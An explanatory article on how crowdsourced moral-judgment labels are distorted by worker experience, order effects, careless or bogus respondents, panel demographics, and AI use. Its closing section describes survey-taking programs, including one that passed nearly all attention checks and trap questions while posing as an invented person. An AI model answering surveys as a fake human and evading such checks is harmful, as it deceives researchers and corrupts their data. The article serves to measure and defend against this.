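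The most obvious remaining explanation is familiarity with the problem. The most direct check would compare people in the same group who had and had not seen the dilemma. Robinson and colleagues made this comparison for performance on a reasoning test, but they don't report one for the trolley problem. Their totals allow a cruder check. In Study 1 the groups differed by 50 percentage points in exposure and by 18 points in willingness to turn the trolley. For exposure to explain the whole difference in willingness, having seen the problem would have to make a person about 37 points less likely to turn the trolley. In Study 2 the corresponding figure is 14 points. An effect of 14 points is believable, but 37 is a lot to attribute to remembering an earlier survey.

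Another question in the same survey suggests that the groups differed in more than familiarity. Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. One will certainly save 200, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read about lives saved and others about deaths, though the numbers were equivalent. The wording moved both groups by similar amounts, roughly 30 points in Study 1, and Robinson and colleagues conclude that experience did not weaken the effect.

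But the standard group chose the certain option more often than the newcomers under both wordings and in both studies, by 12 to 19 points. In Study 1, 48% of the standard group chose it when the question was about deaths, compared with 30% of the newcomers. This difference matters to a developer who wants to know what people think is right, though psychologists who only want to know whether wording matters can ignore it. Familiarity with the problem is an unlikely cause. Only 32% of the standard group in Study 1 remembered seeing it before, so familiarity would have had to raise the share of them choosing the certain option by nearly 60 points to produce the 18-point gap. Even before reading any dilemmas, the people who stay on MTurk probably differed from those who leave, and this may explain some of the gap.

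Robinson and colleagues also had a commercial connection. The ethics protocol carries TurkPrime's name, and a company that supports MTurk studies has an interest in the paper's conclusion that the panel is far from used up. This matters more for the claim that newcomers give good data than for the trolley percentages. The data and code are public, so other researchers can check both the claim and the percentages.

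### When the same people answer twice

Testing the same people twice avoids the problem of comparing different groups. In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015) retested people who had completed 12 tasks for Many Labs, a large replication project, using the same tasks a few days, a week or a month later. The Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant* reports that the average effect fell from 0.82 to 0.63 standard deviations, a drop of nearly a quarter.

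The drop was largest among people who got a different version of a task the second time. They may have noticed what the researchers were varying and brought their second answer closer to their first, though Chandler and colleagues found no direct evidence of how the drop happened. A worker who gets the switch dilemma after having answered the footbridge dilemma is in a similar position.

Asking people whether they remember taking part before is a poor way to find those affected by repetition. Boyes (2016), in *Brain power*, quotes a warning from Chandler and colleagues that self-reports miss some earlier participants, including some whose answers changed a great deal. The exposure figures for the trolley problem are also self-reports.

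The Cognitive Reflection Test shows more clearly what workers learn from repetition, because its questions have correct answers. In the best-known one, the worker has to find the price of a ball that is a dollar cheaper than a bat, when the two together sell for $1.10. Most people think of ten cents first, but the answer is five. In Robinson and colleagues' first study, the standard group got an average of 2.0 of the three questions right, and the newcomers got 1.3.

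Woike (2019), in *Upon Repeated Reflection*, found that some of this apparent improvement in reasoning was memory. Woike gave MTurk workers altered versions of the question. In one, the bat costs $1.00, so ten cents is correct, but 13% gave the original answer of five cents. These people had done far more MTurk tasks than those who got it right. Another version asked for the price of the bat, and the 57% who gave a price for the ball instead answered faster than those who priced the bat. In earlier research that Woike reviews, experienced workers did better on the original questions but no better on equivalent questions with new content.

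Of the workers in Woike's last study who had met the problem before, 63% claimed to have memorized the method and only 28% the answer. Other researchers defend the test because scores still predict outcomes such as results on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, even after people have taken the test repeatedly. This should reassure psychologists who want to rank people by how carefully they think, but it helps AI developers less, because they need each label to fit the particular item being labeled.

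Moral judgments often depend on a small detail, such as the reason for killing the bear in the Delphi examples. An annotator who recognizes the type of case but misses the detail will repeat an old verdict, perhaps quickly and with full confidence. Nobody could spot this from the answer to a moral question alone, whereas Woike's workers revealed it by answering "five cents."

### Whether a practised moral judgment is a better one

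A more flattering explanation for the standard group's narrower gap is that people who have seen both dilemmas before may have compared them, noticed that each trades one life for five, and made their answers more consistent.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested how judging one dilemma affects judgments of the next. Their participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each judged a switch dilemma and another in which someone either pushes a person into the path of a runaway boxcar or drops them there through a trapdoor. They rated the actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Using the switch averaged 3.2 when judged first and 4.2 when judged second, while pushing averaged 5.5 when judged first and 5.2 when judged second.

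Robinson and colleagues' groups differed in a similar way. The standard group was much less willing to use the switch, which people judge much more harshly when they have just considered pushing someone. It was also slightly more willing to push, which people judge slightly more leniently when they have just considered the switch. Part of the apparent effect of experience may therefore be an order effect that began in another researcher's study. The match is only suggestive, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants judged the two cases within minutes of each other.

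Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, found that such an influence can last for hours. They asked MTurk workers whether it would be appropriate to take one patient's organs to save five others, which almost everyone rejects. They avoided the footbridge dilemma because many workers already knew it. Workers who had considered the organ case agreed less than a control group that one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". The difference was still there about six hours later. In a second experiment, it appeared even among people who first rated the principle at the later session.

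Horne and colleagues think people noticed a conflict between their verdict and their principle and revised the principle. If so, the later answer is the more considered one. Only about a third of participants came back for the later session, though their first answers did not differ reliably from those of the people who dropped out. The six hours between sessions is also short compared with the months or years that some workers spend on a panel.

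Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the dilemmas affected philosophers about as much as other participants, though philosophers should be harder to sway if repeated thought makes moral judgments steadier. The effect did not detectably differ for philosophers who already knew the cases, claimed expertise on them or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two dilemmas equally bad when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. Half the participants were told to reflect on each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but order affected them as much.

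An order effect may be rational, a possibility Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open. Thinking about the footbridge case may bring up a consideration that bears on the switch case, but a professor of ethics should already be familiar with such an obvious consideration.

Teaching, unlike repetition, seems to change people's moral views for reasons they could defend. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) compared 137 students taking an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton with 62 students who did not take it. They asked about real controversies, such as eating meat and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity. The philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point more than the other students' on a seven-point scale. Students who said they had come to rely less on intuition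 changed their views most. Those who reported more deliberation became more confident but did not change their views more.

The students chose the course and reported on their own thinking, so the study does not prove that distrust of intuition caused the change. Still, they had a semester of arguments on both sides of each question, whereas a worker who sees the trolley problem for the tenth time usually gets no new argument. The link between deliberation and confidence is also a reason not to assume that a confident annotator has reconsidered the question.

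The newcomers' answers are not necessarily the true ones. *Small-scale utilitarianism* summarizes earlier research in which about four-fifths of participants approved of pulling the lever, a figure between those for Robinson and colleagues' two groups in both studies. About half approved of pushing, far more than in either group. The earlier questions described a bystander rather than a driver, and such details can change people's answers. Experience is one of several things that affect the percentages, and there is no uninfluenced public opinion on this dilemma to measure its effect against.

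### From a few dilemmas to thousands of labels

Workers' experience matters most when the labels are supposed to describe what people in general think, because the most experienced workers supply so many of the labels.

Suppose workers with fewer than 1,000 tasks answered the switch dilemma like the newcomers in Study 1, and everyone else answered like the standard group. Then 87% of workers would turn the trolley, but only 76% of labels would favor turning it if the work were divided as it is in TurkPrime's records. Counting labels would therefore understate the share of workers who would turn the trolley by 11 percentage points, whether because experience changes people's answers or because people who stay on the platform differ from those who leave.

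Annotators usually see thousands of different requests of a limited number of types, rather than one dilemma repeatedly, and they often work under written guidelines and receive corrections. The order effects suggest that an annotator who has just read a request for help with a poisoning will judge a question about household chemicals differently from one who has just read about gardening. These influences largely cancel out across a large group if the software shuffles the items separately for each annotator, but they shift all the labels for an item in the same direction if everyone sees the same order. Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of accumulated experience, because every annotator still judges the later items after judging many others.

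Replacing experienced annotators with newcomers would not clearly help. Robinson and colleagues' standard group finished the questionnaire in about a third less time than the newcomers, which might reflect skill or haste. In Study 2, 91% of the standard group passed all the attention checks, against 79% of the newcomers, though experienced workers may have learned to recognize the checks. Comparing long chatbot replies is a long or tedious task, and Robinson and colleagues expect experienced workers to cope better with such tasks, though they had no data on how newcomers perform over several hours.

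These experiments involved short questionnaires or a single course, and none followed annotators through months of labelling. A developer could measure the effect by giving annotators the same few hundred moral comparisons in their first week and again several months later, with a new group of recruits answering each time. If the original annotators' answers change but the two groups of recruits answer alike, the work is probably changing the annotators' judgment. If the annotators who stay already differed in their first week from those who later quit, the difference between experienced and new workers comes from who stays.

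## One survey on two panels

Robinson and colleagues studied only MTurk workers, so their results don't show how those workers compare with people on other panels or with the public. In *Online panels in social science research* (2019), Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues gave the same survey to 474 MTurk workers and 782 members of market-research panels. The survey included a trolley problem, and the researchers could measure inattention, non-naivety and demographic skew in the same people.

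The MTurk workers met the usual requirements for experience and approval ratings. The other participants came through Prime Panels, a service that draws on several companies' panels. Members of those panels seldom take part in psychology experiments. Everyone completed a personality test, the Cognitive Reflection Test and five short experiments, and said after each task whether they had seen it before.

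The paper lists Prime Research Solutions, the firm behind Prime Panels, among its authors' employers. Leib Litman, one of the authors, co-founded the firm, which was earlier known as TurkPrime and now trades as CloudResearch. Authors with ties to the firm had a commercial reason to hope that the panel would give good data after screening.

### Inattention and familiarity in the trolley answers

The survey opened with a four-question screening test. Each question gave a word from the personality test, such as "moody", and asked which other word was closest in meaning. People who knew little English or clicked without reading would fail. Among the MTurk workers, 94.1% answered all four questions correctly, compared with 68.3% of the Prime Panels members. Prime Panels normally turns away anyone who fails, but here everyone finished the survey, so the researchers could see the answers of people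 who would usually be rejected.

Four attention checks appeared later in the survey. In one, participants had to select "Satisfied", and in another they had to say whether they agreed that they were not reading the questions. The table leaves out the few MTurk workers who failed the screener.

| | MTurk | Panel, passed screener | Panel, failed screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 446 | 534 | 248 |
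| Passed all four attention checks | 90% | 78% | 45% |
| Would turn the trolley | 78.2% | 89.3% | 79.8% |
| Would push the bystander | 30.5% | 31.4% | 37.8% |
| Gap between the dilemmas | 47.7 points | 57.9 points | 42.0 points |
| Said they had seen the trolley problem | 61.2% | 11.0% | 23.8% |

Panel members who passed the screener distinguished between turning and pushing significantly more sharply than either of the other groups. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, marital status and race, though they did not adjust for religion.

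The MTurk workers and the panel members who failed the screener were about equally willing to turn the trolley, but probably for different reasons. More than half of those panel members also missed at least one attention check. Nine in ten MTurk workers passed every check, but most of them already knew the problem.

When Chandler and colleagues left out the MTurk workers who had seen the trolley problem, the difference between MTurk and the panel members who passed was no longer statistically significant. They write that the differences "disappeared", which is too strong. The 173 workers left had a gap of 51 points, so about seven of the original ten points of difference remained, and a difference of that size is hard to detect with so few people. Familiarity explains more of the difference on the switch dilemma. Among workers new to the problem, 85.5% would turn the trolley, which closes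 about two-thirds of the difference between MTurk's 78% and the panel's 89%.

We can also use these figures to compare workers on the same panel who had and had not seen the dilemma, a comparison Robinson and colleagues did not report. If half the workers got each dilemma, about 74% of those who had seen the problem would turn the trolley, 12 points fewer than those who had not. That gap is close to the 14 points that familiarity would need to account for in Robinson and colleagues' second study, but far below the 37 points in their first. Workers who had seen the problem had probably also been on MTurk longer, so part of the gap may come from differences between workers who stay on MTurk and those who leave.

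On the disease problem, MTurk workers chose the certain option more often than the screened panel members did, by 10 percentage points when the question was about lives saved and by 4 when it was about deaths. Familiarity with the problem made no visible difference, since leaving out the workers who had seen it before changed the MTurk percentages by less than half a point. Robinson and colleagues' experienced workers also favored the certain option, and familiarity did not seem to explain their preference either.

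### Who was missing from MTurk

Chandler and colleagues measured skew by comparing both groups with the American National Election Studies, an academic survey that uses a probability sample. Its researchers choose people at random instead of letting them sign up.

| | MTurk | Panel, passed screener | National sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 70% | 43% | 34% |
| 60 or older | 4% | 26% | 33% |
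| College degree | 65% | 52% | 27% |
| Christian | 46% | 59% | 59% |
| Atheist or agnostic | 39% | 17% | 13% |
| Democrat | 44% | 34% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 8% | 7% | 18% |

On MTurk, people over 60 were almost absent and nonbelievers were three times as common as in the country as a whole. The other panel came close to the national figures for religion and party, but it still had about twice the national share of graduates and less than half the share of Hispanic people. The screener may have contributed to the low Hispanic share, because 12% of those who failed it called themselves Hispanic, compared with 7% of those who passed. Some of the Hispanic people who failed may have been sincere but had limited English.

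The panel matched the country on religion and party, but its opinions still differed from the country's. Panel members expressed more prejudice against minorities and took more conservative positions on policy than MTurk workers did, but the national sample expressed more prejudice and was more conservative than either group. A developer who recruits by demographic quota can therefore still end up with a pool whose moral views differ from the public's.

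One experiment tested whether skew also affects how people respond to a question's context. In random order, participants gave their own view of abortion, from 1 (completely pro-choice) to 7 (completely pro-life), and what they took to be God's view. Among panel members who passed the screener, thinking about God's view first moved their own view about 0.6 of a point towards the pro-life end. Among MTurk workers, the shift was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Only 58% of the MTurk workers believed in God, compared with 80% of the panel members, and nonbelievers have little reason to change their own answer after considering God's view.

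The panel result barely reached statistical significance, but earlier researchers found the same contrast between a nationally representative sample and MTurk. A developer who used MTurk to check whether religious wording affects judgments about abortion would probably conclude, wrongly, that it does not.

### How random answers distort a percentage

Random clicks pull a lopsided result towards an even split, and a short formula gives the size of the effect. If a share e of people answer a yes-or-no question at random, half of them say yes, and the result is

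observed rate = (1 − e) × true rate + e/2

Suppose a developer asks whether it is acceptable for a chatbot to mock a disabled user, and 2% of people sincerely think it is. If 10% of annotators click at random between "yes" and "no", 6.8% of the answers will be "yes" (0.9 × 2% + 5%). This makes the view look more than three times as common as it is. Nearly three-quarters of the "yes" answers come from random clicking, so studying the people who gave them would be a poor way to learn why some people find the mockery acceptable.

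Random answers add the same e/2 to both questions, so it cancels when they are compared, and the gap between them shrinks by the fraction e. With 10% random answers, a true gap of 50 points between two dilemmas becomes 45. But if one group is more careless than another, a difference can appear where none exists. Suppose 2% of both younger and older annotators accept the mockery, while 25% of the younger ones and 5% of the older ones click at random. The survey results will then show 14% of the young accepting it and 4% of the old.

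The panel members who failed the screener show roughly this pattern. About 22% of them said they had seen an obscure question about the height of Mount Everest before, compared with under 7% in the other two groups. If a third of them had answered at random and the rest had resembled the people who passed, the formula would put the share who said they had seen each item at 21% for the Everest question (the actual figure was 22%), 21% for the disease problem (actual 21%), 24% for the trolley problem (actual 24%) and 29% for the Cognitive Reflection Test (actual 30%). Their answers to the trolley problem fit a slightly lower share answering at random, about 27%.

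A developer who knew e could correct the observed rate by subtracting e/2 and dividing the result by 1 − e, but only if careless people answer at random. If eight in ten of them say yes, the 2% in the mockery example becomes 9.8%, and the correction reduces it only to 5.3%.

### Careless answers that lean one way

Much of the evidence on how careless respondents answer surveys comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization. Pew studies "bogus respondents", who make no effort to answer truthfully and want only to finish and collect the reward. They are mainly a problem in opt-in polls, which, like MTurk and Prime Panels, let anyone sign up.

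In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) compared more than 60,000 interviews from six sources. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, lived outside the United States, repeatedly gave written answers that did not fit the question, or approved of everything. By this definition, 7% of respondents were bogus on a crowdsourcing site, 4% to 6% on three opt-in panels, and 1% on two panels that recruit by post from randomly chosen addresses.

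Among bogus respondents, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Barack Obama's health care law, though few people like both. Some of this follows from the definition, which counted people as bogus if they approved of everything. But when Kennedy and colleagues excluded respondents who approved of everything, 80% of those who had taken the survey more than once still approved of the health care law, compared with about half the public at the time. On the crowdsourcing site, removing bogus respondents lowered the share who thought the country was heading in the right direction from 37% to 33%.

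This is directional error, and it matters most for labelling tasks that ask whether something is acceptable, because people who like to please can just say "yes". Choosing between two replies offers no "yes", but people can still favour a reply because of its position. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analysed a November 2024 survey of 11,114 people that included a two-option question about whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay legally. 43% chose "should not" when it came first, and 34% did when it came second. The difference would be the same if 9% of people always picked the first option.

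Mercer also tested ways of finding the people responsible. One was to ask four trap questions about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, which 10% claimed to have done. Removing the 18% who failed at least one of these questions cut the order effect on the immigration question from nine points to four. It also cut the share of people who said yes to at least ten of 15 unrelated questions from 7% to 1%. A commercial screener from CloudResearch, which also supplied the sample, would have rejected nearly half of all respondents for a similar improvement.

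Another method made the data worse. Pew asked people for their names and addresses and kept only the people it could find in a voter register. Many careful people declined to give their details, while many careless ones agreed, and the order effect on the immigration question rose to 14 points.

Even successful cleaning can move a result away from the truth. Before any screening, respondents' reported votes in the 2024 election split evenly between Trump and Kamala Harris, though Trump had won by about two points. Removing the people caught by the traps put Harris three points ahead, and the commercial screener put her six ahead. The sincere respondents leaned towards Harris, while people with the most obvious data problems said they had voted for Trump by margins of about 30 points, so the two errors had offset each other. Mercer doubts that the bogus respondents favour Republicans. In an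 earlier study, similar people claimed by even larger margins to have voted for Joe Biden, the winner in 2020, so they seem to name whoever won.

A pool of annotators could have the same problem if careless people guess at the popular answer to a moral question and attentive people lean the other way. Removing the careless people would then expose the skew without correcting it, so the developer would need to address both the carelessness and the skew.

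Bogus answers are also more common among people who claim to belong to certain groups. In another opt-in survey, Pew Research Center found that 24% of people who claimed to be Hispanic also claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 2% of other respondents. Insincere respondents often claim to belong to groups that researchers want to reach, or simply say yes when asked if they are Hispanic. Many labels that seem to record a minority's moral views may therefore come from people outside it.

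According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, opt-in polls can come close to random samples when measuring what all adults think about a topic such as the president, but they fail more often on rare views and on young adults. For moral labels, this suggests that bogus respondents usually won't change a clear majority verdict but may badly distort the measured size of a small dissenting minority.

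### The 2018 drop on MTurk

In the summer of 2018, researchers noticed a surge of poor answers on MTurk, often from the same few locations. Written answers were phrases such as "good study", and many researchers suspected bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically.

In *After the Bot Scare*, Moss and Litman traced the suspicious locations to about 60 server farms, buildings full of computers that people can route their internet traffic through to hide where they are. They surveyed more than 140 workers who had sent most of their tasks through these servers, and 100 other workers for comparison. Everyone passed two tests for bots, including a hidden form that only a program would fill in. When shown a picture of an aubergine, 89% of the suspicious workers called it a "brinjal", the usual word in India, while 95% of the others called it an eggplant. Most of the suspicious workers also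 failed the synonym screener.

On the trolley problem, more than 80% of these workers said they would turn the trolley, much like other workers, but most also said they would push the bystander. Random clicking would have brought both figures towards 50%, so their answers were not random. Workers would raise both figures if they agreed with whatever the question proposed, or if they recognized "save five people" without understanding the rest. A developer who collected their judgments would have concluded that most people find it acceptable to push someone in front of a trolley. Moss and Litman had no comparison group of Indian workers with good English, so a sincere cultural difference could explain part of the result.

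Later work supports their explanation of where the bad answers came from. *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, by Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026), reports four studies over five years on MTurk and Lucid, a large marketplace for survey participants. They attribute most of the bad data to fraudulent users outside the United States. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Litman's team interviewed suspicious participants by video and found people on Facebook buying and selling MTurk accounts.

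Moss and Litman wrote for CloudResearch, which sells tools that block such workers, and Litman is also an author of the later paper. The video interviews are hard to dismiss, but the company benefits if researchers believe the problem is foreign fraud and its software can stop it. Pew's crowdsourced sample from spring 2019 gives some independent support. About 5% of those respondents had internet addresses outside the United States, and removing them lowered the share of bogus respondents from 7% to 4%, so foreign workers accounted for some of the problem but not all of it.

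### Panel quality since 2018

Most comparisons since then have put MTurk at or near the bottom. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, found that participants from Prolific and CloudResearch passed more attention checks, followed instructions better and gave more meaningful answers than those from MTurk, the survey company Qualtrics or a pool of students. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, participants passed an average of 2.28 out of three attention checks on MTurk, 2.36 on Qualtrics, 2.52 on Pollfish (which reaches people through their phones) and 2.79 on Prolific.

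The worst figures for MTurk come from *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025). Between May and September 2024, they recruited three groups of American workers: one with no entry requirements, one that needed a 95% approval rating, and one that needed Amazon's Masters qualification, which Anthropic had also required when it began collecting its 2022 data. The survey contained two sums, two obviously true statements (for example, that someone who runs a marathon in extreme heat is likely to be tired), and one absurd statement (that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad).

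Nearly everyone could do the sums, but fewer than 20% of the workers in each of the first two groups passed all five checks, compared with at least 90% of the Masters. The scoring was strict, because only the strongest possible disagreement with the cancer statement counted as correct. But the Masters also answered more consistently. Participants answered eight questions about phone use and then reworded versions of the same questions, and Shimoni and Axelrod calculated how closely each person's two sets of answers matched. The average correlation was about 0.7 for Masters and 0.11 for workers without requirements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Even the few ordinary workers who passed every check averaged below 0.5. A second experiment with new participants and a questionnaire about boredom gave similar results.

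The 95% approval rule, which both Robinson and colleagues and Chandler and colleagues had used, no longer made a detectable difference. A likely reason, according to Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, is that universities generally expect researchers to pay everyone who finishes a study, so careless workers are rarely rejected and keep high ratings.

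Masters are attentive, but choosing them brings back the other two distortions. They are experienced, so many will know the standard dilemmas. In the main experiment they were also older than other workers, averaging 45 against 33 for workers recruited without requirements, although careless workers may have misreported their ages. Nobody outside Amazon knows how many Masters there are. Shimoni and Axelrod recruited 161, which would be plenty for a psychology experiment but few for producing a large set of moral labels.

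Other panels involve a similar trade-off. In *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, Stagnaro and colleagues (2026) compared 13,053 people from nine sources and found that samples with demographic quotas resembled the public more closely but often answered less carefully. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, Prolific and CloudResearch participants were careful but less representative, Lucid participants were more representative but less careful, and MTurk did badly on both. A panel's makeup can also change suddenly. In July 2021 a blogger with an audience of mostly young women recommended Prolific as a way to earn money, and enough of them joined to distort its demographics.

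Attention checks can ease the trade-off. Stagnaro and colleagues found that two checks near the start of a study improved the quality of the answers without making the sample less representative. That supports Chandler and colleagues' earlier recommendation for Prime Panels to recruit a broad group and remove careless people early. The checks work best against people who don't read the questions. An AI system answering in a person's place would have no trouble with a synonym for "moody" or a statement about a tired runner.

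## AI systems answering in place of people

A worker can answer a survey or labelling task with AI by pasting the questions into a chatbot and submitting what it writes, or by handing the whole task to an AI agent, a program that reads web pages, clicks and types on its own. Researchers have measured chatbot pasting since 2023 and found a lot of it on some panels. They disagree about agents, which can pass for people but may not yet be doing so in large numbers.

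### Workers who paste in a chatbot's answer

About six months after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid MTurk workers a dollar each to summarize medical abstracts in about 100 words. They trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed from summaries by ChatGPT, then ran it on 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It attributed 33% of them to a chatbot under a strict threshold and 46% under a lenient one. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written.

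With so few summaries, sampling error alone widens the range to between 20% and 61%. The researchers also chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for chatbots, so the estimate is a poor guide to how often workers use a chatbot when they only have to choose between two replies.

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave the same task to 168 people on Prolific and again estimated that about a third used a chatbot (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). In a further experiment with 720 people, the estimate was 28% when the researchers said nothing about chatbots. It was 16% when they asked people not to use one and showed the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy. Of 31 workers whom the strictest tests caught, 11 later admitted using a chatbot.

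Fewer people seem to use AI to answer ordinary surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk, based on recorded copying and pasting and on whether participants said they had used AI. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 19%. But *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar rate from a larger sample. About 9% of its 928 Prolific participants submitted text in mid-2025 that their keystrokes could not account for, even though the researchers had tried to deter them.

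Some higher figures measure something different. Nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used chatbots in some of their survey work, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, but that figure covers past surveys as well as the current one. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That is an upper limit on AI use, since people also copy and paste for innocent reasons.

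Preference data consists mostly of clicks, and people who paste in chatbot text may still do their own clicking. Xu and Malkin used a multiple-choice question to check whether participants had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but only 67% of the flagged participants did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. Nearly all the flagged participants (41 of 46) came from MTurk and nearly all the others from Prolific, so the gap may only reflect differences between the panels. But the keystroke data show a similar pattern within Prolific, where people with suspicious text also answered rating scales less consistently.

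If this is typical, pasted text matters mainly as a sign that the same person's clicked answers are unreliable. The problem could be worse in labelling than in surveys, because a chatbot saves more effort in comparing two long replies than in answering a survey question. Some labelling also involves writing, as Anthropic's did in 2022.

### A program that passes attention checks

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys in the character of an invented American with an assigned age, education, income and home state. It ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. Westwood gave it 20 attention checks from published research, 300 times each. It passed 99.8% of the 6,000 trials, and all 10 errors came from two of the checks. It also never claimed to have visited the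 moon or been elected president, so trap questions like those Mercer used on opt-in polls would not catch it either.

A correct answer to an attention check is no longer good evidence that a person read the question, because AI programs can also answer correctly. These checks can even increase the share of answers that come from AI. If 10% of a pool's answers come from AI and 20% from careless people, a check that removes all the answers from careless people and none from AI raises the AI share to 12.5%.

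Westwood's experiment does not show how many respondents in real surveys are AI, and Westwood acknowledges that nobody had a precise measure. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the program "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time", but that figure is the pass rate on attention checks in Westwood's own surveys, where the program did not have to get past a working panel's safeguards.

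In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) mainly object that Westwood conflates people who get a chatbot's help with their answers, programs that complete a survey when someone gives them a link, and programs that operate on a panel without human help. A program on a panel needs an account with a believable history and has to avoid attention from a company that tracks devices and compares behaviour across many studies. Leib Litman of CloudResearch made the same point to the Association for Psychological Science, comparing Westwood's test to taking money from a piggy bank and a real intrusion to robbing a vault.

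Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood did not release the program's code, so nobody can check the central results. Keeping a working tool for survey fraud private is reasonable, but other researchers then have to rely on Westwood's account. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the letter in May 2026. One of the letter's five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

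The distinction between passing a survey and staying on a panel is sound, but it leaves out an easy way for AI answers to get onto one. A real person can open an account, pass the identity check, build up a history and then let an agent do the work. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, describe the people behind AI survey answers this way, as participants trying to earn a few dollars. Whether many of them do this would have to be measured.

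### Counting AI on working panels

For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a team led by Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, recruited 5,200 people through 13 arrangements on 10 platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk as automated, and at most 1% everywhere else.

The study used Prolific's AI detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a trial in which the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, each of which took the survey 25 times, so the trial is a weaker test of how the tool handles unfamiliar systems. The study also admitted only participants with high approval ratings, and a less selective one might get more AI responses.

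Prolific paid for the study. Gordon and one other author work there, a third has advised the company, and the remaining authors are academics who told Retraction Watch that Prolific did not pay them. Prolific has a direct interest in the result because it advertises a "100% Human Guarantee" and credits researchers with double the cost of any participant it flags. Westwood declined an invitation to join the study and objects that outsiders cannot verify it, because Prolific has not given them access to the tool.

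Gordon and colleagues doubt that even the flagged MTurk responses came from chatbots. Those responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots the team ran through the survey outscored people on nearly every measure. Simple scripts, which have been a problem in online surveys for decades, fit the evidence better. This evidence covers only the responses the tool caught, and a capable agent that got past it would look like a good participant.

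Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, examined how often real people fail tests meant to detect AI. They put 12 such tests into a survey and gave it to AI agents, members of seven panels, and 211 people who took it in person. Some tests were useless because many of the people failed them. The researchers kept five that detected the agents and that fewer than 2% of the verified people failed, then counted anyone who failed at least one.

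| Source | People | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

These rates are well above the 1% that Gordon and colleagues found outside MTurk, but differences in what the two teams counted may explain much of the gap. Prolific's tool looks for automated software, while a person can fail one of Zhang and colleagues' tests by looking up an answer or pasting in text. The higher figures are therefore better read as the share of suspicious responses than as the share of agents. Zhang and colleagues, who are university researchers, could not statistically distinguish the failure rate on Prolific from that of people tested in person, which gives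 some support to the company's account of its own panel. However, a 2026 preprint, *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data*, documents irregularities in data from Prolific and argues that researchers should not rely on even the most reputable platforms to ensure data integrity.

MTurk again performs worst. Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers at the end of July 2026, which reduces the damage to future datasets but does not repair those that developers collected there after chatbots became common.

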